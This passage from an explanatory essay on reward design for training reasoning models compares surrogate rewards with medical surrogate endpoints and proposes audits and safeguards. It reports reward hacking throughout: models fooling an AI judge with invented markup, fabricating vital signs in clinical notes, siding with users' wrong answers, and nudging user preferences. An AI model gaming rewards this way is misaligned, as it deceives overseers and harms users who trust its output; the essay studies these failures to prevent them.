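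Step grading may also punish valid methods that the grader doesn't expect, which is one reason that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives for rewarding only outcomes. Under Palandye's reward, for example, a solution that takes a different route from the reference earns less even if every step is right. Mang and colleagues told Gemini to write rubrics that any valid method could satisfy, but they still warn that a fixed reward model may undervalue new methods as the trained model improves. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about designing computer chips. A program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but someone who grades the design process must already understand good chip design.

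Process rewards have one safety advantage that doesn't depend on better reasoning. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that is rewarded for how satisfied its users say they are. It could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judged each action when the assistant took it, later changes in the users' preferences wouldn't increase the reward for that action.

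DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning within a year. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one language model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and another, the verifier, that looks for faults in them. A further check, meta-verification, tests whether the reported faults are real. Training encourages the proof-writing model to find and repair faults in its own work before it submits a proof. As the proofs become harder to verify, the team spends more computation on checking them and uses the results to retrain the verifier, although the need for retraining was one of the earlier objections.

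This doesn't show that the earlier objections were wrong. A proof problem often has no short final answer to check, so an outcome reward was hardly practical. The verifier is also still a model that can make mistakes.

### What a score for the steps adds

Once training uses a score for the steps, that score is also a surrogate and can fail in the same ways as a correct answer. Mang's reward model scored solutions from 0 to 10. Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those that scored 0 were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10. Training on the score could make these high-scoring false positives more common, because they receive the same reward as sound solutions.

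Yan and colleagues measured how much a process score adds to what a team already knows. Their agents wrote software tests for known bugs in 158 tasks, producing 1,255 records of their work. A good test had to fail on the faulty code, pass after the real repair, and still fail after an unrelated change. Only 208 attempts met this standard. AI judges scored each record without seeing the repair.

The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen good attempt above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions based on the visible result (whether the test ran, and whether it failed on the faulty code) and the cost of the attempt had an AUC of about 0.83. Adding scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge raised this by 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.081). None of the four smaller judges (4 to 14 billion parameters) clearly raised the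 AUC.

Eight simple counts could replace most of the large judge's contribution. They included how many files the agent had read, how often it had searched and whether it had ever run its own test. When the prediction included these counts, the judge added only 0.020, and under a stricter calculation the gain might have been zero. A developer who wants to monitor agents should probably start with the counts. They would make a poor reward, though, because an agent can easily learn to open more files without reading them properly.

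The judge was more useful when the visible result revealed little. In 722 attempts, the test ran and failed on the faulty code, as a good test should. Of those with above-median process scores, 42.0% were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest. This is encouraging for finding unsound reasoning behind right answers, where the visible result is also the same for every solution. However, Yan and colleagues didn't use the scores for training, and 91% of the good tests came from two software projects.

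The experiment also shows how easily the outcome can leak into a process score. The large judge's standalone AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831 when it was given the visible result. A judge told that the final answer is correct may similarly approve the reasoning because of the answer. The developer would then reward the answer twice while believing that one reward was for the steps.

Testing a grader against another automatic measure can hide such problems. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a score meant to detect when two models disagree about refusing a request, based on only the first 50 characters of each response. The score had an AUC of 0.985 when compared with a keyword search of the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 when compared with judgements of the full responses. The score and the keywords had both picked up the models' stock opening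 phrases.

Weon and Kang also cite Zhang's 2026 audit of scores for individual steps. Zhang replayed the work to find out which steps had affected the result, and none of the scores identified those steps better than chance. A developer who relies on a step grader therefore needs a sample of human verdicts, and has to renew it as training changes the solutions.

### Machine-checked proof

A program can check the reasoning itself when the model writes its argument in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The argument begins with a precise statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

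To prove that 16/64 = 1/4, for example, a model can reduce the claim to 16 × 4 = 64 × 1, which the kernel confirms by arithmetic. A proof that strikes out the sixes would need a general rule that a shared digit can go. For digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, that rule is

$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c} = \frac{a}{c}$$

The rule fails for 12/24, so no valid proof of it exists and the kernel will not accept the argument.

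The reward is still pass or fail, as in other RLVR, but it is given for the argument. An unsound proof can earn it only if the kernel has a bug or the checking program allows an unproved assumption. Otherwise $q_0$, in the notation of the earlier sections, is zero, and the surrogate and the true endpoint are the same for the formal proof itself.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained to write programs together with proofs received much less reward on new problems than on its training problems. But any proof that the checker accepts is equally valid on both, so overfitting made the model less capable without making its accepted proofs less trustworthy.

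The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts a list, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the model can prove it. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone therefore has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. This matters most when the model also writes the statement. The proved statement is then a surrogate for the intended one, and a weaker statement is easier to prove and earns the same reward.

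A valid proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have reproduced the proof from its training data, or submitted hundreds of attempts until the kernel accepted one. Lean also has commands that search for parts of a proof automatically. The kernel doesn't check any prose the model writes before the formal proof, so that prose could be as irrelevant as the search logs from the wrong mazes. Machine checking can therefore guarantee that a proof is sound without providing evidence that the model's reasoning trace is faithful.

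## What the drug cases suggest about reward design

A proof checker helps only when someone can state the problem formally. For other problems, a developer has to train on a surrogate that might fail. Drug regulators have had to rely on such surrogates for decades. They adopted many of their safeguards after particular drugs failed, and most of these safeguards have a counterpart in model training.

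### Rechecking the surrogate when the treatment changes

Bone density misled researchers about fluoride but is a good surrogate for most modern osteoporosis drugs. For this reason, *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* says a surrogate is useful only if researchers specify the outcome, the class of treatment and the population. Many researchers don't. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an analysis of trials from 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of the 109 reports that relied on a surrogate discussed whether it was valid.

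Even blood pressure has this limit. The evidence that lowering it prevents strokes comes from drug trials, but some doctors now treat high blood pressure with renal denervation, a procedure that destroys nerves near the kidneys. CONSORT-Surrogate notes that nobody has yet shown that lowering blood pressure this way also prevents strokes.

A training team could write down the scope of its evidence in the same way. It might record that accuracy and soundness improved together when it changed the mix of training problems, for models of one size, on competition mathematics. The team would then need fresh evidence for a new base model, type of task or training method. The maze experiments show why, since the same reward made traces more valid on one kind of maze and less valid on another.

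Schultzberg simulated what happens when a team ignores such differences. The offline score predicted user benefit well for prompt changes (a trial-level R-squared of 0.72) but hardly at all for swaps of the underlying model (0.02). A release rule fitted to both kinds of change together was supposed to keep harmful releases below 5%, but when the team applied it to model swaps, 10.6% of the releases were harmful. Under a rule fitted to model swaps alone, the team would have tested every swap directly.

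### Looking for harm outside the score

Torcetrapib improved cholesterol but raised blood pressure, and more patients died. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes a similar case, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. American regulators approved it in 1999 and European regulators in 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. A later trial followed 4,447 patients for six years. Adding rosiglitazone to standard drugs did not reduce their cardiovascular risk, and more of the patients taking it went to hospital with heart failure. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010.

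Just as a blood sugar test could never have revealed this, an accuracy test can't reveal most of the harm that training might do to reasoning. Developers therefore have to measure other properties. Besides soundness, these could include whether the model still discloses the hints it uses, whether it stays accurate when the numbers in a problem change, and how well it performs on tasks unlike those in training. It makes sense to measure many things early. A broad panel of proteins, measured in stored blood samples from the torcetrapib trial, revealed trouble after three months.

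CONSORT-Surrogate points out that trials built around a surrogate tend to be small and short, so they often miss harms. An evaluation large enough to measure accuracy may likewise be too small to find a rare fault. If graders read 300 solutions and find no fabricated result, the true rate of fabrication could still be about 1%.

### Small gains

In one of its confirmatory trials, bevacizumab delayed the growth of breast cancer by less than a month, and patients did not live measurably longer. A small improvement in a surrogate is weak evidence of benefit, even when the improvement is real. Trials with a surrogate as their main outcome also overestimate the benefit of treatments by more than 40%, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

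CONSORT-Surrogate recommends that researchers report whether they sized their trial to detect the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a benefit to patients. A training team could similarly work out, before a run, how large an accuracy gain has to be to predict a gain in soundness. If past comparisons give no such threshold, as with the five invented recipe changes, no accuracy gain is enough by itself to support a claim about reasoning. The team may still want the new recipe for users who only need answers.

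### Provisional acceptance

Accelerated approval worked fairly well for bevacizumab, whose confirmatory trials produced results quickly, but badly for Makena, whose trial was slow and whose manufacturer resisted withdrawal.

A developer can follow the better drug cases by starting to grade the reasoning before the new model is released, keeping the old model ready, and writing the rule for going back to it before anyone sees the grades. Otherwise a team that likes its new accuracy score will explain away a bad result. The rule shouldn't depend on understanding what went wrong. Buyse and colleagues note that a surrogate that works for individual patients can fail across trials for several reasons, and that the available data often can't identify the biological ones. The team can go back to the old model while it investigates.

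The people who designed a reward are probably not the best people to audit it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that drug manufacturers have little incentive to run studies that might discredit the surrogates behind their own products, and wants public agencies to fund such studies. It also proposes that the FDA review every accepted surrogate once a year and retire those that don't predict benefits to patients. The FDA's table lists more than 200 surrogates without the evidence for each, and companies treat a listing as a sign that a surrogate is acceptable. Developers could easily make the same mistake by trusting a reward because it appears in many published training recipes.

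### An audit of rewarded solutions

The confirmatory test for a training recipe can be quite simple:

1. Before training, set aside a large collection of problems and keep them out of the training data. Afterwards, have the old and new models attempt each problem once.
2. From each model's solutions that earned the reward, draw a random sample.
3. Remove anything that identifies the model, and shuffle the two samples together. Add some solutions with wrong answers and some with planted errors.
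4. Have two graders judge each solution as sound or unsound by a written standard, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them should know which recipe produced which solution.
5. When all the grades are in, compare the share of sound solutions in the two samples.

The wrong answers in step 3 stop graders from assuming that every answer is right, because people and models may forgive bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Yan and colleagues found that a large AI judge distinguished good attempts from bad ones better once it knew the visible result, which suggests that the result influenced its scores. Showing it the correct repair made no measurable difference. The planted errors show how often the graders miss a flaw. Blinding won't be perfect, since training often changes the length and style of solutions, so an experienced grader may guess which model wrote them.

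#### How many solutions to grade

Suppose 90% of the old model's rewarded solutions are sound, and the team wants to detect a fall to 80%. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}\right)^2}{(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}})^2}$$

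where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares, here 0.85. The two terms in the numerator are 0.99 and 0.42, so

$$n = \frac{(0.99+0.42)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 199$$

The team has to grade 199 rewarded solutions from each model, or 398 in all. It would still have a one in five chance of missing a real drop of this size. It would need 266 from each model to reduce that chance to one in ten.

This assumes perfect graders. If graders accept 90% of sound solutions and 15% of unsound ones, true soundness rates of 90% and 80% appear as 82.5% and 75%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, and the required sample grows to about 466 solutions from each model. Improving the graders can therefore save more work than it takes. Using only one solution per problem also helps, because solutions to the same problem tend to have the same flaws, so two of them provide less information than two independent ones.

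#### Reading the result

When the share of right answers with sound reasoning falls from 90% to 80%, the share of all attempts with both a right answer and sound reasoning can rise or fall, depending on accuracy. If accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, this second share rose from 45% to 56%. If accuracy rose only to 52%, it fell to 41.6%. In both cases, a user who sees a right answer has less reason to trust the argument behind it. The rule for going back to the old recipe should therefore set a limit for each share.

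The team should also compare the two models on only the problems both got right, which may require a larger sample. It should repeat the training before drawing a conclusion about the recipes.

### Random audits of accepted changes

A team that trains models frequently can't audit every recipe. Schultzberg shows that if the team accepts changes with a large accuracy gain and examines only the doubtful ones, it won't see where this policy fails.

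Schultzberg's argument applies to any rule that releases a change without a test when its offline score is high enough. Under such a rule, the team can compare real outcomes only for the changes it still tests, which are those with middling scores. Schultzberg proves that the data from these tests are compatible with any rate of harm among the untested releases, from zero to 100%, so no analysis of those data can show whether the rule still works for high-scoring changes.

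The remedy is to test a random sample of the accepted changes anyway. The sample has to be random because changes picked for looking suspicious aren't representative of the rest. In product testing this needn't delay a release, since the company can keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, large gains in the offline score no longer bring proportionate benefits to users, as might happen if developers had learned to tailor changes to the judge.

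| | No audits of released changes | 40% of released changes audited |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the team detects the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Harmful releases after the problem starts | 59 | 23 |

Without audits, the team released about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were harmful, although the rule was supposed to keep that share below 10%. The 1.7% comes from a monitor that watched the ordinary tests and raised a false alarm before the problem began in 4.7% of runs. With audits, the team typically noticed the problem after three or four periods. At a lower audit rate, the team would still notice it, but later.

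Auditing a training recipe means grading about 400 solutions. A team that accepts ten recipes a year on accuracy alone and audits four of them at random would grade about 1,600. Auditing a few rejected recipes would also be wise, because a recipe might improve reasoning without raising accuracy, just as interferon gamma prevented infections without changing the surrogate.

Schultzberg also warns that if developers keep adjusting a change until its score just passes the threshold, the released changes will cluster at the point where the rule is least reliable.

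### Limiting optimisation against the reward

Audits find damage after training, but a developer can also try to prevent it, for example by stopping training earlier. The reward can't show when to stop, because true quality may start to fall while the reward is still rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that, at least when developers optimise prompts against a judge, a stopping rule needs separate evidence of quality that the optimisation can't influence. In training, a small set of graded solutions at each checkpoint could provide this evidence. It would have revealed the decline in the model trained on cave mazes, whose valid solutions peaked before training ended.

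#### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that tricks are fragile. An odd piece of formatting may fool a grader only in one exact form, so a slight change to the model would lose the reward. Real ability should survive slight changes. They therefore penalise the model for reaching places where the reward is steep:

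$$\text{maximise}\quad J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\nabla J$ measures how sharply that reward changes with the model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one doesn't hold the model close to its starting point.

The experiments tested the method on GSM8K word problems with two small models. One reward compared answers with the answer key. The other came from a small language model, which saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on new problems, measured against the answer key.

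| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, answer key | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, answer key | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, AI judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, AI judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented markup, and the larger model ended up with almost no correct answers. The steepness of the reward rose as they started doing this, so it could also serve as a warning sign.

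The benefit was much smaller with the answer key, where there was less to exploit. These experiments also measured only correctness, and the theory gives little reason to expect the reasoning to improve. A model that has memorised an answer will probably still give it if its parameters change slightly, so such a shortcut needn't be fragile. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could even favour a wrong solution if the reward around it is flat.

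#### Envelope sampling

Another approach is to collect a few expert labels and use them to correct the surrogate, in this case an AI judge, before training against it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs the experts should label.

A random sample of outputs from the current model tends to miss the errors that matter. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have a fault that the judge rewards, and training multiplies the odds of such outputs by 150. Their share rises from 1% to 60%. Experts who review eight outputs would have only an 8% chance of seeing a faulty one before training, but would almost certainly see one afterward.

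Envelope sampling develops this idea. For each output, the team works out how likely a model would be to write it if trained on each reward reasonably close to the current judge. The highest of these probabilities determines how often to sample that output for labelling. In practice, the team can train a trial model against the uncorrected judge and sample from it, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs.

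The method rests on a bound for the loss from training on the corrected reward $r$ instead of the true reward $h$:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}(h-r)$$

The strength of optimisation is $\beta$. The variance measures how much the two rewards still disagree on the kind of outputs the experts labelled. The factor $C$ is large if training could lead to outputs that were rare in the labelled sample. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case value of $C$.

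In one experiment, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored how complete the notes were, so the model could raise its score by inventing vital signs such as a pulse or temperature. A stronger model stood in for an expert, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing only eight labelled notes.

| | Before training | Labels from the starting model | Labels from envelope sampling |
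|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the stand-in expert (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Completeness, the surrogate, improved in both cases, so it alone would not have revealed the difference between them. If 1.6% of the starting model's notes are bad, a sample of eight would include at least one bad note only about 12% of the time.

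The other experiment used trivia questions for which the user had already suggested a wrong answer, and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but after 256 labels chosen by envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. These figures come from a calculation for a model restricted to two possible answers, so real training might give less clear results.

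The guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers usually can't verify. This is a strong assumption when the judge is an answer key, because the key gives full marks to an unsound solution with a right answer, and a grader of soundness would give it none. Neither experiment measured reasoning, but the practical advice still applies. A team with a limited grading budget should use much of it on solutions from a model already trained on answers in a trial run, because a shortcut that is rare in the starting model may be common in the trained one. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the extra weighting matters mainly when the judge overrates several kinds of faulty solution by different amounts.

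### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Developers have an easier task than drug regulators in some respects. They can give the same problem to the old and new models, restore the old one at any time, and have someone else regrade a disputed solution years later, all without giving any patient a placebo. Hard2Verify took experts over 500 hours for 200 difficult solutions, so an audit of 398 might take about 1,000 hours. Makena's confirmatory trial took nine years, whereas five full-time graders could finish this audit in five weeks, and school problems would take far less time.

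Other differences make the developer's task harder, mainly that RLVR optimises the surrogate directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that strong optimisation drives models towards behaviour that the reward can't distinguish from good work. They add that retraining the evaluator alongside the model may leave both with the same blind spots. Evidence about a surrogate can therefore go out of date during a single training run, which has no close parallel in medicine.

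Recipes also change quickly. The evidence for bone density took more than a decade to assemble, but osteoporosis drugs changed slowly enough for it to remain useful. A team that wanted 20 comparisons of recipes, with about 400 graded solutions in each, would have to grade about 8,000. By the time it finished, it might be using a different base model and different tasks. Developers will therefore probably rely more on repeated audits of current models and less on validating a surrogate once.

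The true endpoint is also less clear for reasoning than for drugs. Doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, but the physicists who graded solutions for Yeadon and colleagues couldn't always agree on whether a solution contained an error. Some of this disagreement comes from different standards, such as whether to accept an argument that omits a routine check. A team can set its standards in writing before the audit, but if another team sets different ones, their results won't be comparable. Medicine has milder versions of this problem, as in the dispute over whether lecanemab's effect on Alzheimer's disease is large enough for patients to notice.

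### Whether a quick correction is enough

A developer might object that most of this caution is unnecessary. Regulators are careful because a bad drug kills people and a trial takes years, whereas a developer can replace a bad reward in an afternoon and retrain the model. It would then be better to train on answers, watch for problems and fix them as they appear. The objection is partly right. If a model is still in the laboratory, or its users can check every answer themselves, a mistaken reward wastes little more than computing time.

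But a team can only correct a fault that it has noticed. Unsound reasoning behind a right answer fails no tests and draws few complaints, and in Schultzberg's simulation a team without audits almost never discovered that its rule had stopped working. If people are using the model in the meantime, they may act on its arguments, and other developers may train new models on its solutions, and restoring the old version would not undo either of these effects.

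The correction can also fail. In their clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge before training, using expert labels on ordinary notes. The model still learned to invent vital signs, because the correction did not remove the fault that led to this.
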